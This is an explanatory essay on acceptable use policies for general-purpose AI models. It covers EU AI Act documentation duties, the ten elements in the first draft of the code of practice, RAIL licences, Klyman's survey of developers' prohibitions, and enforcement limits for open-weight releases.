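# Acceptable use policies for general-purpose AI models: what they should contain, and what a code of practice should require

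## What an acceptable use policy is and what the EU AI Act asks for

An acceptable use policy is a document in which a provider states what users may and may not do with its product and, often, what happens if they break the rules. Operators of public computers, websites and social media platforms wrote such policies long before AI companies did. In AI, the product is usually a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems, as the large language models behind chatbots are. Because such a model can in principle produce almost any sort of content, its provider cannot prevent every harmful use through design, and rules for users address some of the rest.

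The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mentions acceptable use policies in two annexes but does not define them. In November 2024, the first draft of a voluntary code meant to help providers comply with the Act expanded on this with ten elements that every policy should contain. The final code of July 2025 dropped the list and asked only for a link to the policy or a statement that none exists. Whether removing the list lost anything of value depends on what each element achieves, for which providers, and how strongly a regulator can enforce it. The hardest cases are providers that let anyone download their models.

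### Policies, licences and safeguards

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's 2024 Stanford University survey of thirty developers' policies, defines an acceptable use policy as any developer's policy that determines how people can or cannot use a model ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose one). The AI Office's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) defines it more loosely, as a set of rules on how people can use a service or technology. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, though independent experts wrote the draft. A month later, the AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shortened the definition to guidelines for users on what counts as acceptable use. Klyman explains that developers make their policies binding by including them in a contract, either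 their terms of service or the model's licence.

This is why people easily confuse the policy with the documents around it. A licence grants permission to copy, run, change or pass on the model. Terms of service govern access to a service the provider runs, and cover accounts, payment and liability as well as conduct. The use policy may be part of either document or a separate text that they refer to. In 2024 Google and Stability AI had standalone policies, Meta wrote its restrictions into a custom licence for its Llama models, and the image company Midjourney put its restrictions in its terms of service. Under the second draft of the code, signatories were to keep these documents consistent where several of them described a model's restricted tasks.

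A model card, the description that developers publish alongside a model, differs from an acceptable use policy. It commonly names intended and out-of-scope uses, but it is not an enforceable contract, and licences and terms of service do not generally refer to it. If a card describes medical diagnosis as out of scope, a hospital that uses the model for diagnosis anyway has disregarded a warning, but it has also broken a licence term if the licence incorporates a policy containing the same sentence.

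An acceptable use policy sets rules for users, whereas technical safeguards act on the model. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests or use a classifier to filter its outputs. Many developers use their policy to decide what the model should refuse, but policies and safeguards never match exactly. Developers train models to be polite, for example, without forbidding users to elicit rude responses. Conversely, AI21 Labs forbade users to post its model's output without human involvement on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. Refusals and filters could not enforce that rule, because the breach happens after the model has produced the text.

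### Hosted models and downloaded weights

How well a provider can enforce its policy depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so every request passes through them, and users must accept the terms to get an account. A provider that detects a breach can warn the user, limit the number of queries or close the account. However, close monitoring can invade privacy, and, as Klyman notes, stricter enforcement can also make a model refuse more harmless requests.

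Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produced) and run it without the provider. The provider then sees no requests, has no account to close and cannot recall the copies. A user with modest skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The provider's remaining option is to sue for breach of the licence, but it must first learn of the breach, identify the person and be able to prove the use. In 2024 Klyman observed that nobody had yet tested the legality of enforcing the restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of licences that let people download and modify a model but forbid listed uses. He added that hardly anyone was paid to enforce them. He still defends such restrictions, on the modest ground that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule that no one polices.

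Enforcing a use policy depends on control over the model, and the wording of the licence does little to change that. Once downloaded, a model whose licence forbids forty uses is as hard to police as one whose licence forbids none. Some control remains where an open-weight model runs as a hosted service. The provider may host the model itself, and a cloud company that hosts someone else's weights can monitor its own customers and cut them off.

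EU lawmakers have since made a similar distinction in rules on AI-generated sexual images. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Its recitals list usage restrictions among the safeguards a provider might adopt, along with refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. They single out providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a web interface, as able to track and report misuse. The corrective steps they expect of a provider depend on how it released the system, including whether the release was open-source. The regulation shows that lawmakers accept the premise that a provider's duties should fit the tools it has, but the ban covers AI systems, not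 general-purpose models as such, so it doesn't settle any question about use policies for models.

### The duties in Article 53

The European Commission's *Article 53* (official online text, as of 27 July 2026) sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether for payment or for free. Point (a) of the first paragraph requires providers to draw up technical documentation, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Point (b) requires separate documentation for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. This documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. Points (c) and (d) concern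 copyright and a summary of the training data.

Annex XI lists the minimum documentation required under point (a), and Annex XII does the same for point (b). Both lists include "the acceptable use policies applicable". The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires everything on its list only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The European Commission's *Annex XII* has no such clause, so its text gives a small provider no basis for telling downstream customers less than a large one would. Neither annex requires anyone to publish a policy. Authorities receive the documentation on request, and downstream providers receive theirs because they intend to use the model. Only one of the four duties, the training-data summary, requires publication.

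### Must a provider have a policy?

The word "applicable" makes it unclear whether a company that places a model on the market without a use policy has broken the Act, or only has to tell those entitled to know that it has no policy.

The case for a breach starts from the words "at a minimum". The documentation for downstream providers must contain the elements of Annex XII, and a file without a policy lacks one of them. The entries on outside hardware and software, software versions and training data all carry the words "where applicable", but the entry on use policies does not, which suggests that the drafters did not mean it to be conditional. Requiring a policy also serves the purpose of the documentation, since a downstream provider can plan its product better if it knows which uses the model's provider forbids.

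On the other reading, providers only have to disclose. "Applicable" means whichever policies govern the model, and there may be several or none. Klyman reads the Act this way, and finds no obligation to enforce a policy or to restrict any particular use. The rest of Article 53 supports him. When the legislators wanted a policy to exist, they wrote that providers shall "put in place a policy", as they did for copyright two lines below the duty to document. So does the treatment of licences. Annex XII lists "the licence for the model" unconditionally, yet the second draft of the code allowed a provider without a licence to describe how it gives access instead. If it is no breach to lack a licence, it is hard to see why it would be a breach to lack a use policy.

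The drafters of the code eventually adopted the disclosure reading too. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide for the Linux Foundation's European branch, reports that the third draft accepted "none exists" as an answer, and credits the change to open-source advocates. A concession won by lobbying is weak evidence of what a statute means. The contrast with the copyright duty is better evidence, and it makes the disclosure reading more convincing than the alternative. On that reading, the missing "where applicable" means only that a provider may not leave the entry blank.

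Whether the Act requires a policy matters less than it may seem, because neither annex sets any standard for a policy's contents. Even if the Act did require one, a provider could comply with a single sentence forbidding illegal use, so a list of necessary elements has to come from another source.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts some providers from the documentation duties in points (a) and (b), including both annexes. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, usage, modification and distribution. It must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and usage. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

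The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, give more detail on the first condition. As Osborne sets out, a licence still qualifies if it requires users to credit the original provider and to pass the model on under identical or comparable terms. A provider that charges for the model or otherwise monetises it loses the exemption, though placing a model in an open repository does not by itself count as monetisation. The requirement to publish information on "model usage" could refer to instructions for running the model at least as easily as to a use policy, and nothing in the article ties it to forbidden uses.

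A licence that forbids listed uses does not plainly "allow" usage, so an open provider that writes a binding use policy into its licence may lose the exemption and then have to document the policy. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address how much a licence can restrict use before this happens.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A model falls into this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A provider that releases such a model openly must document its use policies like everyone else, even though it has no more control over the people who download the weights than a small laboratory with a small model has. The Act bases the duty on how dangerous the model is, regardless of how well the provider can enforce a policy.

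### What a code of practice adds

The Act leaves much of the detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes that cover at least the duties in Article 53 and the further duties for models with systemic risk. A code should state its objectives and contain commitments or measures to achieve them. The AI Office may invite providers to sign, but signing is voluntary. Signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is published. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a law firm note, called this arrangement "comply or explain".

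Signing the code gives a provider less protection than following a harmonised standard would. Meeting a standard would bring a presumption of conformity, which means the provider would count as compliant on the points the standard covers, but a code brings no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council relied on this "limited legal effect" in 2026 when they removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal implementing act and left it the task of assessing whether a code is adequate. The preamble to the first draft of the code had already stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

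Critics still complained that the drafts asked for more than the law did. Freshfields found obligations in the first draft that the Act does not contain, and a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft, taken as a whole, still exceeded the Act's substantive duties. A voluntary text cannot create a legal duty, but that answers only part of the complaint, because a company that declines to sign must justify its alternative to an authority that can compare it with the code.

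Demands on a provider can therefore have three degrees of force. A duty in the Act, marked by "shall", binds every provider in its scope, whether or not the provider has signed the code. A commitment in the code binds those who sign. A signatory that fails to keep a commitment has not necessarily broken the Act, but it can no longer rely on the code to show compliance on that matter and has to prove it another way. An encouragement binds no one. A required element of a use policy is one that a signatory must include to keep its commitment, and a recommended element is one it can leave out without breaking any commitment.

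The first draft is unclear about whether "should" creates an obligation, which matters because its passages on use policies rely on that word. Signatories "commit" to draw up the documentation in a table and keep it current, and "are encouraged" to consider whether they could disclose some of it to the public. According to the table, a valid policy "should contain, at minimum, the essential elements", and signatories "should" disclose a working link to it. A few rows further down, they "shall" disclose the link to the licence. It is doubtful that the drafters intended a difference, since they described the text as high-level and light in detail. The more natural reading is that the ten elements were required, because signatories committed to the documentation in the table and the table made the elements a condition of validity, but a signatory could have argued the opposite. The second draft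 removes the ambiguity by heading its table as information that signatories "commit to drawing up", with the essential elements included, and keeps "are encouraged" for disclosure to the public.

The Commission could also make an element legally binding. Article 53(6) lets it amend both annexes in light of technological developments, and Article 56 lets it issue common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Either step would bind companies that never signed the code, but not open providers that meet the conditions of Article 53(2), because that exemption removes the underlying duty along with the annexes. A regulator can ask those providers for a use policy but cannot require one.

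## Use restrictions on AI models before the code, up to 2024

### From research networks to online services

One well-known early acceptable use policy governed NSFNET, the network that the US National Science Foundation funded from 1985 to 1995 to connect universities and supercomputing centres. Congress had authorised the foundation to support computing primarily for research and education, which the foundation read as ruling out commercial use. *Re: access to and acceptable use of NREN networks* (Partan, 1992), a mailing-list post, reproduces the policy of February 1992, which has only eleven clauses. The first gives the network's purpose as open research and education and declares every other use unacceptable. Eight list acceptable uses, such as applying for research grants or announcing, but not advertising, new products for use in research. The other two list unacceptable uses: for-profit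 activity outside the stated purpose, and extensive private or personal business.

The foundation widened the policy by rewording its purpose. According to a workshop report quoted in the later mailing-list discussion *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, traffic before mid-1990 had to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". From June 1990, the purpose was to support research and education in and among academic institutions. The 1992 text added the research arms of companies engaged in open scholarly work.

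The policy had no clause on monitoring or penalties. The foundation did not inspect traffic, and it investigated misuse only when someone reported it. Even honest users could find the rules hard to apply. For example, a parent could email a child at university about coursework, but could send family news only if such private use was not extensive.

Employers' policies reversed these proportions. The SANS Institute's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2014), a free template from a computer security organisation, forbids seventeen kinds of system and network activity and seven kinds of email activity, and describes these lists as incomplete. It also states a purpose and scope and sets security rules, including a screensaver that locks after ten minutes. It allows the company to monitor equipment and traffic at any time for security and maintenance, and to discipline or dismiss employees who break the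 rules.

This template covers most of the ten elements that the AI Office later asked of AI providers in its first draft. It includes a purpose statement, a scope, forbidden actions, security rules for users and notice of monitoring. It lacks four others, namely a list of permitted tasks, a warning stage, an account of how monitoring affects privacy and a signed acknowledgement. The template also lets the security team approve exceptions in advance, which none of the ten elements provides for.

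The draft's list resembles a workplace template, which helps to explain why it suits some AI providers better than others, though nothing in the draft indicates that it was based on one. An employer owns the equipment, sees the traffic and can dismiss the user. AI providers have similar control when they host a model, but not when users download the weights.

Online services extended acceptable use policies from the workplace to the public. In *Acceptable Use* (June 2020), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell observed that nearly every company selling software as a service had such a policy in its terms. Some rules were routine, like the ban on breaking the law, and others resembled a code of conduct. Nearly every provider also reserved the right to remove any person or content for any reason or none.

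Mitchell also pointed out that a company can ban racist tirades in the chat rooms it runs, but if its software is open source, anyone can download it and run a chat room that allows them. He argued that companies might still care, because the association hurts their marketing and recruitment and because staff want their work to do some good. He proposed a licence that forbids using the software for any purpose the company's online policy prohibits. A further clause could let the company object to any other use it found offensive and give the user thirty days to stop.

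### How AI companies and governments took up the form

Companies selling access to language models adopted the online-service version of the acceptable use policy. In 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly published best practices, which Klyman reproduces in an April 2024 post. They advised developers to publish usage guidelines that prohibit material harm, such as through spam or fraud, to name the domains that need extra scrutiny, and to rule out some uses altogether, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Unlike the NSFNET policy, this advice covered enforcement, including rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity.

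Governments then began to ask for policies of this kind. In voluntary commitments to the White House, first made in July 2023, AI companies agreed to report publicly the domains in which use of their models was appropriate or inappropriate. The G7's code of conduct asked for the same. Of these, only China prescribed both the content of the rules and the response to a breach. Its interim measures of July 2023 required providers of generative AI services to act against users who broke the law, by warning them, limiting functions or suspending service. According to Klyman, Chinese guidance of February 2024 specified 31 safety risks that developers had to prohibit, including subversion of state power.

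### Licences that restrict use

For downloadable models, the solution resembled Mitchell's. The RAIL Initiative, a group promoting Responsible AI Licenses, organised a symposium on the idea in 2020. It then helped write a licence for BLOOM, a large language model built by the open research collaboration BigScience, according to the group's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. The licence, called the RAIL License v1.0, is dated 19 May 2022 (BigScience, 2022).

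The licence gives anyone a free, worldwide and perpetual right under copyright to copy, modify, host and redistribute the model. An attachment lists forbidden uses of the model and anything derived from it. One clause prohibits generating text in any context without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The restrictions also cover the output, so a user who produces a text lawfully can still break the licence by how they use it later. BigScience based some of the restrictions on the limitations described in BLOOM's model cards, which made contract terms of what would otherwise be warnings.

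Paragraph 5 obliges licensees to require all their own users to comply with the restrictions, which would stop applying after the first resale or modification if they bound only the first person to download the model. If a company retrains BLOOM to answer customers' questions and sells the result to a bank, it may set its own price and most of its own terms, but its contract with the bank must include the restrictions, and the bank must impose them on its users. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, an early licence from a project that builds code-generating models, likewise allows redistribution under any licence that includes the clauses on responsible use and is consistent with them.

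The consequences of a breach are less clear. Under the termination clause in the BLOOM licence, a licensee loses its patent licence if it sues anyone for patent infringement over the model. For forbidden uses, BigScience instead reserves the right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise". The copyright licence is "irrevocable" but also subject to the licence's terms. The right to restrict use is of little practical use against a copy running on someone else's computer. In the later BigCode Open RAIL-M licence, BigCode made the legal position firmer by making compliance with the list a condition of the rights granted. On an ordinary reading, someone who puts the model to a forbidden use then has no permission to use it at all, and BigCode does not need to terminate the licence separately.

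In August 2022 the collaboration published a version for any machine-learning model, the BigScience (2022) Open RAIL-M License. In an accompanying FAQ, BigScience described the text as almost the same, with the words "information and/or content" added so that the restrictions would also suit models that produce more than text. By 2024, according to Klyman's post, other developers, including BigCode and Databricks, were using restrictions identical or nearly identical to BigScience's, and Google's policy for its open-weight Gemma models somewhat resembled them.

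### The dispute over the word "open"

Advocates of free software object to these licences on principle. The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out licences that restrict use in a particular field. A licence with a list of forbidden uses meets neither definition, even if the restrictions are sensible. Klyman accepts that, by definition, open-source software and models cannot have use restrictions. A public licence database similarly listed BigScience's RAIL licence under "Proprietary Free".

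The groups behind the licences replied by defining openness differently. For BigCode, it means that users can use the model, modify it and share even commercial versions without paying royalties, and the restrictions are there to prevent misuse. The OECD's *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, presents "open" and "responsible" as the licence's two main features. BigScience gave a fuller justification in the preamble to its first licence. It argued that language models raise concerns ranging from racial discrimination to the handling of sensitive information, and that a community that releases one should take tangible steps against inappropriate use. It denied wanting to impose its values on users.

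This reply defends the restrictions but does not answer the critics' objection, which was to calling such a licence open. The word matters more because the AI Act attaches an exemption to free and open-source licences. BigScience's denial is also hard to defend fully, because any list of forbidden uses that goes beyond the law reflects somebody's values.

The restrictions also applied to legitimate work. In the thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, which yjernite opened on BigScience's page, a researcher in linguistic steganography, the study of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, objected to the disclosure clause. Labelling the text as machine-generated would defeat much of the purpose, but the clause applied in any context, with no exception for research.

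Other critics doubted whether the licences worked. Klyman reports three legal difficulties. First, RAIL texts are copyright licences, and it was unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. Second, one legal critique held that licensees must pass the restrictions on to anyone they give the model to but need not enforce them, and that the original developer cannot sue those recipients. On this view, nobody has both the right and the incentive to enforce the restrictions against them. Third, the restrictions may not apply to other software that receives input from the model.

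Klyman notes in the licences' favour that companies tend to comply because a breach carries legal risk. He also credits BigCode's licence with requiring developers who modify the model to share the existing model cards and document their own changes to a high standard. A regulator interested in documentation could value that duty even if the list of forbidden uses proved unenforceable.

### Klyman's survey of thirty developers

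Earlier research that Klyman cites had found that open-weight developers increasingly used licences with a standard set of restrictions. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, carried Meta's Llama 2 licence. Klyman's 2024 study compared what the policies of thirty developers prohibited. He started from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford database covering more than 75 developers of general-purpose models. For each developer he checked the terms of service first, then the licence of its best-known model, and then any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. He counted a policy only if it was binding, named prohibited types of content and plausibly covered the developer's models. By April 2024 he had found thirty such policies, with fifteen in terms of service, ten in standalone documents and five in model licences. Twelve of the thirty developers released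 the weights of their main models, and nineteen were headquartered in the United States.

Klyman then read each policy line by line, listed every distinct prohibited use, and reread all thirty to check them against the full list. Klyman counted a policy under a category only if its wording was nearly identical to the category's. The result was 127 categories and a table showing which developers named each one.

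This method precisely records how developers phrase their rules, but it measures strictness poorly. A policy that simply bans "harmful content" may forbid more than a policy that lists twenty specific items and still score lower. The sample also includes only developers that had a policy, so the study cannot show what share of all developers had one.

All thirty policies banned illegal content, and most also forbade users to interfere with the developer's operations or to pass off machine-generated content without adequate disclosure. Below these general bans, agreement fell away:

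| Prohibited content | Policies naming it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

More developers' policies name misinformation than child sexual abuse material, and Klyman infers from this that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. This inference is weaker than it looks, because all thirty policies already cover child sexual abuse material through a general ban on illegal content. Much misinformation is lawful, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to name it.

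Among developers that kept their weights private, Anthropic named 69 prohibited uses, Cohere and OpenAI 46 each, and Perplexity 12. Among those that released weights, Meta and Stability AI named 44 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named 6. Open-weight developers named more uses on average, 24.5 against 20, but this difference may mean nothing, since the standard deviation within each group was at least three times as large. Klyman's suggested explanations are that many open-weight developers copied long standard lists from RAIL licences, that those without any policy were left out of the comparison, and that a prohibition is easy to add when nobody can enforce it.

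### Where the policies diverged

Developers disagreed most about lawful but sensitive uses. Nine startups, including Anthropic and OpenAI, prohibited political uses such as campaigning or lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. DeepSeek and Together broadly prohibited some types of sexual content, whereas Meta and Mistral prohibited only content related to prostitution or sexual violence. AI21 Labs banned misinformation outright, while the Technology Innovation Institute banned only verifiable disinformation spread with intent to harm. Baidu and DeepSeek prohibited content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state, using language from Chinese regulatory guidance. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses to allow partnerships with armed forces.

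Some restrictions protected the developer's business more than the public. Six developers banned users from training other models on their models' outputs, and another sixteen banned them from building a competing service, which had much the same effect. A regulator that asks for "unacceptable uses" without defining the term will receive these commercial terms along with the safety rules.

Vague terms also caused problems. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to operating "heavy machinery" if they risked death or injury, but did not define the term. Klyman points out that a company using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have broken the licence. Bans on drug-related content could also hinder social services that advise drug users on reducing harm.

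Klyman calculated the share of the 127 categories on which each pair of developers matched, meaning that both policies named a use or neither did. BigCode, BigScience and Databricks matched on more than 90 per cent, as expected given their shared licence text. Anthropic matched Amazon, and each of the other outside developers on Amazon's cloud service, on less than 60 per cent. Because uses that neither policy names count as matches, the measure makes developers with short policies look alike and those with long ones look distinctive. Even so, a cloud company offering models from seven developers would have to apply several substantially different sets of rules to its customers, and Klyman found little evidence that such companies were doing so.

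### Open models without a policy

Many developers had no policy at all for some of their models. Klyman, in *Foundation Models Without Acceptable Use Policies*, gives seven examples, all with downloadable weights:

| Model | Developer | Licence | Guidance on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | Alibaba Cloud | Tongyi Qianwen licence | Research and commercial use allowed |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | EleutherAI | Apache 2.0 | Mainly for research; no dealings with the public without supervision |
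| MusicGen-Large | Meta | Creative Commons, non-commercial | Further risk evaluation needed before use in applications |
| Phi-2 | Microsoft | MIT | Production use without evaluation out of scope |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral | Apache 2.0 | None |
| MPT-30B | Databricks | Apache 2.0 | Not for deployment without further training |
| Grok-1 | xAI | Apache 2.0 | Language tasks such as question answering and coding |

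Meta, Mistral and Databricks are also among the thirty developers with policies, so developers often decided release by release whether to apply one. Mistral restricted how customers could use its models through its own service, but anyone could download Mixtral-8x7B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without use restrictions. Some models without a use policy still had restrictions. Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL limited use by companies with more than 100 million users and prohibited training other models on its output.

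Klyman offers several explanations for why some models have no use policy. Developers of research models may fear that restrictions would deter safety researchers from attacking the model to find its weaknesses, and some models may be too weak or too little used to present much risk. Commercial developers may want to avoid putting off customers' cautious lawyers. Some developers expect the companies that build on their model to set the rules, and others publish before the documentation is ready. In his earlier post, Klyman also reports the view that use policies are appropriate for finished AI systems but not for the models inside them. If that view is right, a missing policy is not a defect in a model's documentation, as long as the downstream provider knows it has to write one.

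### Enforcement in 2023 and 2024

Developers were much more likely to publish their rules than to disclose how they enforced them. In 2023, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten leading AI developers on what they disclosed. According to Klyman's post, all ten disclosed which uses they permitted, restricted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced their policy, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing it.

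The next edition, in May 2024, reported more disclosure. Of fourteen developers, ten disclosed some general details about enforcement, seven disclosed whether they gave users a justification, and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. The group of companies had changed, so the two sets of figures do not measure the same developers' progress. General details also leave most questions about enforcement unanswered. Google, for example, disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, which could mean that nobody broke the rules, that filters blocked prohibited uses first, or that Google had not checked for violations. Klyman found that social media companies, by contrast, regularly published reports on how they enforced their rules.

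Developers also made few exceptions for users with a good reason to break a rule. Klyman cites research on seven major developers with use policies, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. A researcher who tried to make a model produce prohibited content to report the weakness risked losing their account. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement in such cases. An exceptions clause like the one in the SANS template would have addressed part of their complaint.

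### What the drafters could call common practice

The entry on use policies in the first draft of the code told signatories to provide details "based on common practices across providers". The drafters were well placed to know these practices, because Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the transparency index, was a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright.

By late 2024, leading companies commonly published lists of forbidden uses, and existing policies commonly banned illegal use. Four or five other categories were common enough that the drafters could have used them as a shared core. A longer list of mandatory prohibitions would have required them to choose between developers' differing rules on politics, sex and weapons. They avoided that choice by asking for a section on unacceptable uses and letting each provider decide its contents.

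For several of the other elements, there was little or no evidence of a common practice. Klyman had coded prohibitions, so his study could not show how many policies stated a purpose, defined their scope or required an acknowledgement. Policies typically authorised developers to limit or close accounts, but this did not amount to publishing criteria for doing so, and providers of online services had long preferred to keep their discretion. The draft's provisions on warnings, suspension and termination therefore went beyond what most companies were used to disclosing. Developers of open-weight models had even less to draw on, since some attached a list of forbidden uses to the download and others attached nothing.

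## The first draft of November 2024 and its ten minimum elements

### The text of 14 November 2024

The drafters of the code began work in October 2024, and the Commission published their first draft on 14 November. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), they drew on a consultation and a workshop with model providers, and participants had until 28 November to comment. The drafters conceded that they had lacked the time for detailed proposals, but they were specific about acceptable use policies. Most entries in their table of documentation are a few sentences long, while the entry on use policies refers to the draft's only appendix.

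Under that entry, a "valid" policy should contain "at minimum" the elements in the appendix, which are:

1. a statement of why the policy exists;
2. its scope, meaning who it applies to and which resources it covers;
3. the primary intended uses and users;
4. acceptable uses, including any high-risk applications for which the provider intends the model;
5. unacceptable uses;
6. the security protocols that users must follow;
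7. why and how the provider monitors use, and how this affects users' privacy;
8. how the provider warns users, and its criteria for suspending or withdrawing their privileges;
9. its criteria for terminating accounts, with a reference to the law that applies to enforcement;
10. an acknowledgement by downstream providers that they have read and understood the policy and agree to comply.

Lawyers read the list as a set of requirements. Freshfields wrote that a sufficiently detailed policy "must include" such elements, and *The First Draft General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice* (Levitina, 2024), a commentary from the Swiss firm Logan & Partners, gave businesses similar advice. On that reading, a provider with a binding, carefully enforced list of prohibitions but no purpose statement would, oddly, have no "valid" policy, because the appendix gives all ten elements equal weight.

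The draft was more lenient about testing. The last entry in the same table covers how a provider tested its model, "including if no testing is conducted", so a signatory could report that it had run no tests. The draft had no matching option for a signatory without a use policy.

Two sentences before the list add further requirements. First, the policy should be consistent with the provider's other descriptions of the model. This was sensible, because another entry in the table already covered intended, restricted and prohibited tasks and high-risk applications, so signatories would have documented much of elements 3 to 5 twice. Second, signatories should commit to giving downstream providers all the information they need to comply with existing regulations on their particular use. This goes further than Article 53, which covers only what downstream providers need to meet their duties under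 the AI Act. The draft's wording would extend to, for example, the rules on medical devices or consumer credit, which a model provider may know little about.

### No exemption for open providers

Measures 1 and 2 of the draft, which contain the documentation duties, apply to all "Signatories". The legal text quoted above them includes points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1) but omits Article 53(2), which exempts providers of open-source models from both points.

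The rest of the draft has no such exemption either. The opening principles list open-sourcing among the distribution strategies that measures should distinguish "where applicable", and acknowledge that open-source models have helped AI safety research. The other references are in the part on models with systemic risk, where an explanatory box calls for tailoring measures to how a provider distributes its model. One sub-measure there relieves providers of protecting weights they have already released, and another suggests ways of tracking what happens to a model after an open release. None of these passages affects Measures 1 and 2. The draft does exempt small and medium-sized companies from two of the copyright sub-measures.

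An open provider that declined to sign the code would still have had no obligation to provide a use policy. But open providers had a reason to sign, because they had to comply with the Act's copyright duty and the code offered a convenient way to show that they did. On the draft's wording, signing for that reason would also have committed them to the ten elements.

The omission was probably an oversight. The preamble describes the code as guidance on complying with obligations in the Act, and an exempt provider has no documentation obligation. The drafters also warned that they had not yet included all the relevant references to the Act. The AI Office's second draft stated the exemption a month later.

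### One model released in two ways

An invented example shows how the ten elements work. Halden, a small European company, has trained a language model well below the threshold for systemic risk. It sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to Halden's servers. Customers open an account, accept Halden's terms and receive a secret key that identifies their requests. Halden also posts the model's weights on a public site under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004). A recruitment software company wants to use the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company will have extra duties whether it uses the API or downloads the weights.

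Apache 2.0 is a realistic choice for the example. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 223 used this licence. The licence grants everyone a perpetual, worldwide and irrevocable right under copyright to copy, adapt and distribute the work. People who pass the work on must include the licence, mark the files they have changed and keep existing notices.

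Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for a binding use policy. They rely on the broad grant in section 2 and on section 4, which they read as a complete list of the conditions for redistribution. They also mistakenly cite section 9, which concerns warranties that redistributors may offer, as showing that nobody has to accept the licence. Their conclusion still holds because no other section requires acceptance either.

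Putting Halden's policy in the NOTICE file that accompanies many Apache releases would not make it binding. Under section 4, the file's contents are "for informational purposes only" and do not modify the licence. People who redistribute an adapted version need only keep the file's attribution notices, so they could delete the policy.

### Purpose and scope

A purpose statement helps people interpret the rules that follow it. Suppose Halden bans automated posting on public websites. A clearly labelled service that posts flood warnings is probably allowed if the stated purpose is to stop people passing off machine-written text as human, but it may not be if the purpose is to limit traffic. Statements such as "we are committed to responsible AI" do not help decide such cases. A provider should also separate its commercial purposes, such as preventing customers from training competing models,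 from its safety purposes. Halden can explain its reasons without having any control over users, and those reasons are the same for both releases, except that keeping its servers running is irrelevant to people who download the weights.

Levitina treats purpose and scope as one component, but scope is much harder to draft because providers often publish several overlapping documents. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a comparison of language models' terms, gives the example of Google, which has terms for the Gemini API, wider terms for all its APIs and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Users struggle to work out which apply to them. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, had the same difficulty when they annotated the consumer terms of six AI chat services as they stood in November 2025. Google's and Microsoft's terms also covered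 unrelated products, and all six mixed consumer and business clauses.

To avoid this, a scope clause should name the models and means of access it covers and identify the document that prevails in a conflict. It should also state whether the policy covers modified versions of the model and people who use it only through another company's product. The clause may need another sentence about large customers. Klyman notes that developers negotiate custom contracts with distributors and commercial clients, and outsiders generally cannot tell how far these contracts depart from the public policy.

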